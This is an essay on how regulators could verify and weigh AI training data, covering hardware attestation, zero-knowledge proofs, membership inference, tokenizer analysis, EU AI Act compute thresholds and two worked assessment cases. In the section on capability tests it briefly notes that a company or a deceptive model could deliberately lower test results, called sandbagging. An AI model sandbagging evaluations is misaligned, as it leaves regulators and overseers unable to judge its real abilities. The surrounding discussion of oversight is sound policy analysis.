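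Attestation can also cover a description of the data. The auditor and developer agree on a program that, for example, counts the share of chemistry papers, and the chip certifies that the program produced this result from this data. The auditor learns the share without seeing the documents. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested this with simple statistics on BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. The extra time was negligible when the data fitted in memory, but when the program read the data from disk, the job took 9.6 hours instead of 5.5. A regulator could easily accept that slowdown for a sample, but probably not for 15 trillion tokens.

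Frontier training is much harder to check. It involves thousands of chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted result from one chip may not be enough for an auditor, who needs attestations that cover the whole run, from random starting parameters to the released model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most secure hardware in wide use is in ordinary processors, which are too slow for large-scale training. Its design runs the heavy computation on fast, untrusted chips and uses the secure processor to recheck random parts of it.

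Chantasantitam and colleagues don't try to defend against physical tampering, such as tapping the connections to a memory chip. This limit is reasonable for a customer renting a machine from a large cloud company, but less so for a regulator, because the developer under suspicion may own the building and employ the technicians.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. A developer could use one to show that it produced a particular model by running a particular training program on data with a particular hash. An auditor could check the proof in less than a second, without needing the data or having to trust a chip manufacturer.

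The developer has to do a lot of extra computation to produce the proof, because every arithmetic operation must be turned into a mathematical statement. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used had 18,000 steps. Even if each step took no longer to prove than it did for Kaizen's much smaller model, proving the whole run would take about six months.

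Fine-tuning is more practical to prove because developers often freeze the model and train only a small set of added parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that such proofs take about 17 or 31 seconds per step, depending on the number of added parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take two to four days. The proofs are therefore quickest for small fine-tuning sets, which is useful because compute totals hardly reflect such sets.

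Liang and colleagues report much shorter times for their system, at 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Despite its name, which stands for proof of training, the system doesn't prove anything about training data. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the proof shows how well that model did on them. This could help with capability evaluations when the developer won't release the model. The times are sums of separate measurements of parts of the calculation, made with artificial numbers, so nobody has yet shown a complete proof at 13 billion parameters.

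### Evidence from the model alone

An auditor who can't get the data, or doesn't trust what the developer supplied, can look for traces of it in the model. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2 could reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word. If a model reproduces several pages of a private collection, it almost certainly trained on them or on a copy. But models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so failing to reproduce a document is very weak evidence that the model didn't train on it.

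Membership inference looks for subtler signs that a model was trained on a document. In the simplest version, an auditor measures the model's loss on the document and guesses that it was in the training data if the loss is low. But some documents are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them.

Researchers usually report success as the AUC, the chance that a random training document scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Several early studies reported around 0.8, but they had often compared older documents with newer ones. One used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after 2023. Without access to the model, a simple program that looked at which words appeared identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, because it had learned to recognise the period an article came from.

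*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) removed this flaw by using a checkpoint from partway through training and comparing documents the model had already seen with documents it would see later. Since developers shuffle their data, the two groups should be alike in every other way. Six published tests, applied to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

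*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual explanation that larger models train on more data with fewer passes over it, so each document affects the model less.

Tests that use more compute do better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models to learn how the loss on a document differs between models that have seen it and models that haven't. Tests using 128 reference models each were clearly better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. For a model with about a billion parameters, it was 0.553. Training a small model with two passes over half as much data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

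For a model the size of the example, 128 reference runs would take around 8 × 10^26 FLOP, so no regulator will do this for a large model. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how well their test worked on a document and how easily they could extract its text from the model. An auditor could therefore try both the test and extraction, as they seem to pick up different traces of the training data.

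### One document or a whole collection

In the best experiment so far, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, October 2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose which document in each pair to insert. They then compared the result with the institute's own model, whose data was otherwise identical, a comparison no real auditor would have.

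Even so, they could rarely identify a single document that the model had seen once. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the basic test caught 3.8% of the inserted ones, and an improved version caught 8.8%. As with the virology classifier, flags are less reliable when true cases are rare. If 0.2% of the suspected documents had been in the training data, fewer than 1 in 100 of those flagged by the basic test would be true matches.

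Collections were much easier to detect. In 85% of pairs, the model had improved more on the inserted document than on its partner, and these small differences add up across pairs. With 13 pairs, a test would detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The test would need 14 pairs if the comparison model were trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 if it were an earlier checkpoint of the same model. A regulator could realistically ask a developer for such a checkpoint, so the last figure is probably the most relevant.

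Repetition makes documents much easier for an auditor to detect. At the same 1% threshold, the test caught about 79% of arXiv papers that the model had trained on eight times, although this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Later training weakens the traces that documents leave. Documents from early in the run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, but the official post-training preserved 89% of the average effect that remained.

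The collection test needs similar documents that the model has not seen, which can be hard to find. Banaei and colleagues found that their model also got better at predicting arXiv papers that they had not inserted. This improvement (0.042 per token) was larger than the extra improvement from having seen a particular paper (0.023). A careless test could therefore wrongly suggest that a developer had trained on one collection when it had trained on others like it.

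That mistake would be serious in a copyright case, but it might not matter to an assessor interested in the type of data, because the improvement is still evidence that the model trained on papers of that kind. The keeper of a sensitive collection could also prepare for a proper test by writing pairs of similar documents, releasing a randomly chosen one from each pair and keeping the others secret.

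Fine-tuning sets leave stronger traces, and the original base model is often available for comparison. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents a test that compares the two models by running each document through both once and focusing on the tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. The tokens it gets right were usually easy for both models, so they reveal little about what the fine-tuning added.

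### Estimating the mixture from the tokenizer

An auditor can sometimes estimate how much of the data falls into each broad category without using the model. Most tokenizers start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text. The list of merges is often public, even for closed models, because customers need it to estimate their costs. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Data Mixture Inference* that the order of the merges reveals the makeup of that text.

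Suppose the text was a mixture of English and code. In English, "th" occurs 30 times per 1,000 bytes, and a semicolon followed by a new line never does. In code, "th" occurs 5 times and the semicolon pair 20 times. (These frequencies are invented.) If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, it must have been more common in the mixture, so with a share of code c,

20c ≥ 30(1 − c) + 5c

which means that c is at least 67%. If the tokenizer then merged "th" before "()", which occurs 15 times in code and never in English, c can be at most 75%. Thousands of merges give thousands of such limits, and a standard optimisation program finds the shares that fit them best.

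The method's typical error was around 0.02 percentage points on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of five languages, and about 1.3 points for five kinds of English text, such as books, web pages and academic papers. An error of 1.3 points is small enough to distinguish a corpus with 5% code from one with 40%, but the method would miss chemistry papers that made up 0.2%. Applied to commercial tokenizers, it suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5's tokenizer on text that was 63% code and GPT-4o's on text that was 39% non-English.

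These are shares of the tokenizer's training data, which can differ from the model's. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so most of that list reflects OpenAI's choices and is almost no evidence of what Meta trained on. Hayase and colleagues call the tokenizer a leading indicator of a developer's priorities, which seems about right. An assessor could use a surprising estimate as a reason to ask questions, but not as grounds for contradicting a developer's records.

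### How the methods compare

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | What it can show | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The data | Reviewers' time | What the supplied data contains | Works at any size |
| Commitments and partial reruns | Data, code, checkpoints and suitable chips | About 1.3% of training compute, plus reruns | The declared data trained the model, without large additions | 1 billion parameters (memorisation test) |
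| Attested hardware | Signed records from every stage | Under 11% extra time for common operations, beyond secure mode | A known program turned this data into this model | Training, 124 million; fine-tuning, 8 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Only the proof | 882 seconds per step at 10 million parameters | The same, without trusting the chips | 10 million for full training |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities, and preferably a close reference model | From almost nothing to many training runs | Training on a collection, if good comparison documents exist | 1 billion for the strongest tests |
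| Tokenizer analysis | The merge list and sample texts | Up to a day of computing | Broad shares in the tokenizer's data | Commercial tokenizers |

No method for linking a model to its training data has been demonstrated on a training run near the AI Act's threshold. Today a regulator can realistically sample the data, compare it with the developer's records, and run membership tests on collections it already suspects were used. It could also ask developers to file hashes of their data before training. This would take little effort and would prevent developers from changing the record later without being noticed, even if the stronger checks aren't ready.

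### Showing that data was absent

An auditor can show that a type of data was present with a single convincing example, but showing that it was absent requires ruling out every document in every training stage, including stages the developer may not have mentioned. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists this as unsolved.

Failing to detect a document in a model is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. The basic test in the OLMo experiment missed more than 96% of the documents that appeared once in the model's training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also points out that exact membership is not clear-cut, because a document outside the training data can overlap heavily with documents in it, while a paraphrase can carry the same information without matching the original. A developer could train on another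 model's rewrite of a virology paper and truthfully say that it didn't train on the paper itself.

An auditor can get closer to proving that a type of data was absent with a complete record of training. If attestations or reruns cover everything from the random starting parameters to the released model, the developer has no stage in which to hide data, and the auditor can then search the declared corpus. But even a classifier that catches 95% of virology papers would miss 5,000 out of 100,000. Checking the total compute can rule out a large hidden data set, but a fine-tuning set as small as s1's uses so little compute that the check could easily miss it.

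For a few kinds of sensitive data, it may be easier to monitor access at the source. Bloomfield and colleagues propose access logs for pathogen data, which would show whether a developer had ever obtained a restricted dataset. If it hadn't, and no one else had leaked the data, its model is unlikely to have trained on it. They also suggest hiding marks in the data, for example by using alternative DNA spellings that produce the same protein, so that officials could trace a leaked copy. But they acknowledge that such marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. A mark can also only prove that the data was used, since a model with no trace of the mark may have trained on a copy from which it was removed.

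### Authentic data with a misleading description

Even if an auditor proves that a developer trained its model on a particular corpus and nothing else, the developer may still have described that corpus badly. A hash identifies a file exactly but contains no information about the quality or type of data in it.

An auditor can find some errors easily by sampling. If the developer labelled a dataset as general web text but a tenth of it is chemistry papers, the auditor will find the problem by reading a few hundred documents. Checking where data came from is harder, because a reader may not be able to tell whether a person or a frontier model wrote a worked solution, although this greatly affects how much a model can learn from it. To check this, the auditor needs records from when the developer generated the data, such as logs that name the model it used.

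Data quality is the hardest part to check because the developer can pick whichever classifier gives the lowest score, and an attested chip would still certify that score. Training small models on the data gives better evidence, and hashes or attestations can confirm that the auditor's sample comes from the right corpus.

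## Weighing data against compute and capability tests

An assessor who has an accurate description of a model's training data still has to weigh it against the model's total compute and, if the model already exists, against tests of what it can do. Researchers disagree about which of these should count most.

### Compute as the first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would get closer study, including capability evaluations, and the results would help determine which safeguards the developer needs. Such a filter can be wrong fairly often, but it has to be cheap, hard to evade and available early.

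They rate 11 possible metrics on seven features. These are their ratings for the four that matter most here:

| Feature | Amount and quality of data | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | Medium to high | High | Low to medium | Medium |
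| Available before development | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| External verification | Medium to high | High | Medium | Medium |
| Correlation with cost | Medium to high | High | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Need for updates | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |

Compute rates higher than data on four features and ties on the other three. But the ratings are a "first-pass ranking" based on judgement, and the data column combines quantity and quality. Tokens are easy to count, whereas Heim and Koessler write that data quality has no objective or standard measure. Quality alone would presumably rate low for ease of measurement, and probably for external verification too.

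They also argue that compute already reflects the amount of data, because developers choose model size and data set size together, but that it does not reflect quality. The claim about amount is only partly right, because compute reflects how many tokens a model processed but not how many of them were different. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists a language model with 2.6 billion parameters that made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. The compute formula counts this as 10 trillion tokens. By the 2023 formula for repeated data, if it holds for so many passes, they were worth only about 1 trillion fresh tokens.

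Effective compute adjusts a model's compute total for more efficient methods, and a data multiplier adjusts it for better data in the same way. Heim and Koessler think effective compute could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but they advise regulators against using it for now. Researchers haven't agreed on which test to base it on or when to run that test, and a company could deliberately do badly on the test. The same objections apply to a data multiplier.

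Data can still matter under a compute-first system. The Commission's guidelines strongly advise a provider that contests its classification to submit any information relevant to capability, and they list data curation as an example. A provider just above the threshold might therefore argue that its data was mediocre. A provider just below has the same incentive, so an assessor should be equally sceptical of both.

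### Data at the centre

Gupta and colleagues argue that regulators should focus more on the combination of a model and its data than on compute. They say that compute thresholds differ between laws for no good reason, that training keeps getting more efficient, and that small models can match large ones on narrow but risky tasks. In their view, focusing on the model and its data would let regulators use existing laws on sensitive data and act before a developer uses any compute.

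The ImageNet results cited in support of using data as an indicator are a reason to doubt that compute fully determines capability, but they aren't evidence for using data instead. Researchers raised accuracy on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, from 81.8% to 84.4% in under a year while using 42% fewer operations. The models all learned from the same photographs, so the data can't explain the improvement. The 42% is a fall from 17.6 billion operations to 10.2 billion, which must be the operations needed to process one image, because nobody could train such a model with so few.

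Another of their examples does show an effect of data, though on one kind of task. After fine-tuning designed to teach it to use retrieved documents, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model beat the much larger GPT-3.5 at answering questions. They also cite scaling laws, but those mostly show the effect of the amount of data, which compute already largely captures.

In one thought experiment, a model with trillions of parameters is trained only on Shakespeare and so may never be able to reason about chemical weapons. This is a convincing argument that data type matters in extreme cases, but developers train general models on broad web crawls, which differ much less from one another.

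Gupta and colleagues also propose a way to regulate models and data together. They suggest that a model first needs enough parameters to become fluent in a domain, and that better data then improves its accuracy more than greater size does. A regulator could plot fluency against accuracy for each task. If the results were worrying, the developer would shrink the model or remove some data. The idea is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis and say the framework is still being developed. The framework would also require testing trained models task by task, so it is closer to an evaluation-first approach than its name suggests.

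They make a good case for using training data as an indicator for specialised models. For general models, they show that compute is an imperfect guide to capability, but not that an assessor could do better by looking at the data.

### Indicators after pre-training scale

Changes in how developers train models have weakened the case for using compute as a regulatory indicator since 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. In its 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Epoch AI also notes that compute counts leave out reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement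 learning and can strongly affect what that model learns.

Epoch AI recommends that regulators keep using compute because the most capable models will probably still be among those that used the most. It suggests combining compute with automated tests and expert testing, and also regulating applications or whole companies.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) considers what regulators could do if larger pre-training runs stopped being the main source of progress. One option is a data trigger. A company would have to report plans to train on more than a certain amount of data, or on particularly sensitive kinds, and the resulting model would then face capability tests. Caputo's example is a model trained on data chosen to specialise it for biological research.

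He doubts that data will be the main bottleneck, because developers can generate synthetic data. That is a good objection to a trigger based on the amount of text, but a weaker one to a trigger based on laboratory measurements. A model can generate many plausible results about how a virus behaves, but someone still has to do experiments to find out which are true. So a data trigger makes most sense for the kinds of data that are hardest to synthesise.

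*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it despite calls from experts and EU governments. A regulator with that many models to study will have little time for the ones below the threshold. Unusual training data could help it decide which of those to look at, and which models above the threshold to test first.

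### Testing the model itself

One argument against data indicators is that they become redundant once a model exists, because regulators can then test what it can do. On this view, if a model does better or worse on chemistry tests than the quality of its training data would suggest, the test results are the better evidence of whether it is dangerous.

EU law tends to favor capability tests. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to judge high-impact capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, even before their release, according to Stan. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission, and Arab 48 reports that the Commission has been guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow for it.

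Data would be redundant if capability tests were perfect, but a test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in a question can greatly change a model's answer, and that a company or a deceptive model could deliberately lower the test results, which researchers call sandbagging. The Commission also acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first.

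How much the data adds depends on how often the test misses an ability. Let p be the probability, judged from the data, that a model has some dangerous ability, and m the chance that the test misses the ability if it is there. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability that the model has the ability despite a clean result is

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose one model trained on a large, unusual collection of relevant data, so the assessor sets p at 50%. A second developer convincingly excluded the subject, so p is 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

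| Chance that the test misses the ability | Still able, if p was 50% | Still able, if p was 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.05% |

With the weaker test, both models get the same clean result, but different evaluators should probably test the first again, whereas the second may not need another test. With the better test, the data hardly matters. The disagreement over whether evaluations make data redundant may therefore be mostly about how good the tests are.

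Assessors can also examine data before training, when there is no model to test. They can examine planned compute then too, but it doesn't indicate which abilities to prepare for. An assessor who learns that a developer has licensed a large chemistry collection can start finding chemists to write tests.

This advantage is smaller in practice than in theory. The EU's early notification requirement depends on compute, so a provider that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP does not have to tell the Commission its plans. Developers also often choose their fine-tuning data late, and reinforcement learning creates much of its data during training. The "yes" for data in Heim and Koessler's table therefore holds for most pre-training data but not for some of the data that now matters most.

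Data is most useful as an indicator for specialised models below the compute thresholds. A regulator can't test every small model that researchers release, and general benchmarks don't measure what a model that only processes DNA sequences can do. Checking the type of training data is the easiest way to pick out the few models that need a specialised test.

### What counts as compute when a model makes the data

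Developers can use compute to produce or improve data instead of training the model directly, so a count limited to direct training would miss that work. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts compute used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including synthetic data generation. The European Commission adds a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

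| Use of compute | Counted towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | No |
| Training existing parameters that the new model starts from | Yes |
| Training reward models | No |
| Failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
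| Running a teacher to supply its probabilities for each token | Not mentioned, but probably yes under the general rule |

A developer that generates 100 solutions to a problem and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, so discarded samples can add a lot to the total. The public data exception exists because providers may be unable to distinguish public synthetic text from other public text. But a company could reduce its count by publishing its synthetic data, if it was willing to share that data with competitors.

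The rules treat two ways of using another company's model very differently. A developer that starts from the parameters of an open model must count all the compute used to train that model. A developer that trains a new model on the other model's answers has to count only the compute used to generate those answers, and only if they aren't public.

Generating training data with a teacher model often takes little compute. Suppose a developer wants 800,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each from a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters per token, and generates 10 candidates for every solution it keeps. The teacher would generate 40 billion tokens at about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 8 × 10^21 FLOP in total. That is less than a thousandth of the threshold, although a similar number of examples greatly improved DeepSeek's distilled models.

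*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, suggests a stricter reading. On this reading, a smaller version of a model made by distillation, or by storing the parameters less precisely, inherits the original's compute, so it still counts as a general-purpose model if the original did. This makes sense for a model that keeps the original's parameters. For distillation, it is hard to reconcile with the annex, which excludes the teacher's training compute even if the teacher and the student are the same model. The exclusion seems clear when the teacher belongs to another company.

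Curating data adds little to the compute count either. Scoring FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens for educational value took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. That is about 10^22 FLOP at the chip speed and utilisation assumed in the Commission's annex, or a thousandth of the threshold. A developer could therefore improve its data considerably while adding almost nothing to its compute total, even if filtering counts towards it.

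### A curated model just below the threshold

A hypothetical developer has trained a general language model with 30 billion parameters on 33 trillion carefully curated tokens. By the usual formula, training took 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission must decide whether to designate the model under Annex XIII.

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 1.7 times the model's compute, so if the data has a multiplier of 1.7 or more, the model is at least as good as one of the same size trained at the threshold on ordinary data. The best public comparison, by the Apple researchers, found multipliers of 1.8 to 2.8 over the strongest existing filters. Those experiments used far less compute, though, and a filter's advantage tends to shrink as compute grows, so they don't settle whether this model's data reaches 1.7.

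Suppose the assessor's best estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction (a 95% range, with errors spread evenly on a logarithmic scale). The chance that the true multiplier is above 1.7 is then:

| Best estimate | 95% range | Chance of exceeding 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 | 29% |
| 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.7 | 63% |
| 2.2 | 1.5 to 3.3 | 90% |

A different reference data set could easily move the best estimate to another row, so the choice of baseline could determine the outcome of the case.

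The required multiplier is also uncertain, because the guidelines let providers estimate compute within a margin of 30%. The multiplier falls to 1.3 if the true compute is 30% higher than reported and rises to 2.4 if it is 30% lower.

The choice of comparison model matters even more. This model is small for the amount of data it has seen, and better data can't fully make up for a shortage of parameters. With the 2022 scaling-law values used earlier, matching a 70-billion-parameter model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take a multiplier of about 3.9, which is very unlikely even on the most favourable row in the table. The exact number is unreliable because the fitted values vary between data sets, but the direction is probably right.

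Synthetic data could take the model over the threshold without any multiplier. Suppose 5 trillion of the tokens are private text that the developer bought from another company, which generated it with a closed model. If that model uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating the text took 10^24 FLOP and the total is 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If it uses 500 billion, the total is 1.09 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The developer may not know which parameter count is right, because the other company has no reason to disclose it.

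The assessor should ask the developer for:

- the number of different tokens in each training stage, and how often the model saw them
- the amount of synthetic data, which models generated it, how much the developer discarded and whether it is public
- any data ablations against a named public data set, at three or more scales
- the method and likely error behind the compute estimate
- existing test results, and access to the model for new tests

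Most importantly, the legal standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so equalling an ordinary 10^25 model may not be enough to meet it. Because the model already exists, the Commission can test it directly instead of spending months refining a multiplier. The data are a good reason to evaluate the model soon, but not to designate it yet.

That decision would change if the model scored close to the leading models across many subjects and on new questions. It would also change if evidence showed that the synthetic data had taken the compute total over the threshold, which would create a presumption and put the burden of proof on the provider. The case for designation would be much weaker if the model did well only on tests that resemble its training data. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, the model would need a multiplier of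 about 17 to match a model of the same size at that threshold, which is far above any plausible estimate.

A wrongful designation would make a fairly small developer pay for risk assessments, incident reporting and stronger security. The developer couldn't request a reassessment for six months, and would then need new reasons that had arisen since the decision. Other developers might also start disclosing less about their data.

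If the Commission missed a frontier-level model, the model would be in wide use without those duties. The Commission could designate it later, but if the developer had released the parameters openly, nobody could recall the copies.

How certain the assessor needs to be depends on how bad each error is. If missing a model is three times as bad as wrongly designating one, designation makes sense whenever the probability that the model belongs in the category is above 1 in 4. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1 in 2. An assessor who had to rely on the multiplier alone would designate the model in all three rows of the table under the first threshold, but not in the 29% case under the second.

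### A biology model at 10^23 FLOP

The second model has 10 billion parameters, and training it on 1.7 trillion tokens of DNA and protein sequences took about 10^23 FLOP. That compute would have to be multiplied by about 100 to reach the AI Act's threshold, and no realistic claim about data quality could justify a multiplier that large. Comparing the model's general ability with that of a language model would also be meaningless, because it neither reads nor writes ordinary language.

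Like ESM3, it probably falls outside the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models anyway. The guidelines exclude, for example, models that used 10^24 FLOP but can only play chess or model weather and other physical systems.

Lowering the general threshold enough to cover this model would also cover more than 200 others. Epoch AI had identified another 126 that might have reached 10^23 FLOP, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

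So suppose instead that a country has a rule based on data type, and its regulator must decide whether the model needs a full safety evaluation before release. The developer could have trained either of two versions:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Main data | Genomes and proteins of plants, animals and bacteria | The same |
| Viral data | Removed | 50,000 new measurements of how mutations help a human virus evade antibodies |
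| Share of viral measurements, at 1,000 tokens each | None | 0.003% of tokens |
| Training compute | About 10^23 FLOP | About 10^23 FLOP |
| Reasonable first decision | Notification, with a check of the filter | Full evaluation before release |

The 50 million tokens of measurements in version B account for about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and a compute total would not show their presence. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels place data on immune evasion in human viruses in BDL-3 or BDL-4, so these tokens can matter more here than the other 1.7 trillion.

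The regulator should request:

- a list of the source databases, with the number of sequences from each group of organisms
- the rules for removing viral data, and an estimate of how much got through
- every set of laboratory measurements, with any approvals needed to obtain it
- the data for later fine-tuning, including data the developer plans to add
- tests on virus-related tasks, with results for an older public model as a comparison
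- the release plan, especially whether others will be able to fine-tune the model

The decision on version A could change if the developer plans to publish the parameters. Further training on viral sequences restored some of Evo 2's missing performance, so the regulator should ask what version A can do after similar fine-tuning. A full evaluation would also be justified if the regulator finds that the filter missed many viral sequences or that the model does well on viral tasks despite the filtering.

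For version B, one clean test result shouldn't be enough to drop the concern. If the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, and the test misses 30% of such cases, a clean result still leaves a 23% chance. A second clean result from a test with the same miss rate would reduce it to about 8%, but only if the two tests fail for different reasons. The regulator could be less cautious if the measurements covered a harmless property, or if the model would stay in a secure research environment.

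An unnecessary evaluation of either version could delay work on vaccines or treatments, and a university laboratory may have nobody to handle the paperwork. A regulator can reduce these burdens by setting firm deadlines and paying for the tests. Wrongly clearing version B could give many people access to a dangerous ability, and the regulator could not undo the mistake if the parameters were public. A delay of a few weeks is probably justified for version B, but not for every model that reads DNA.
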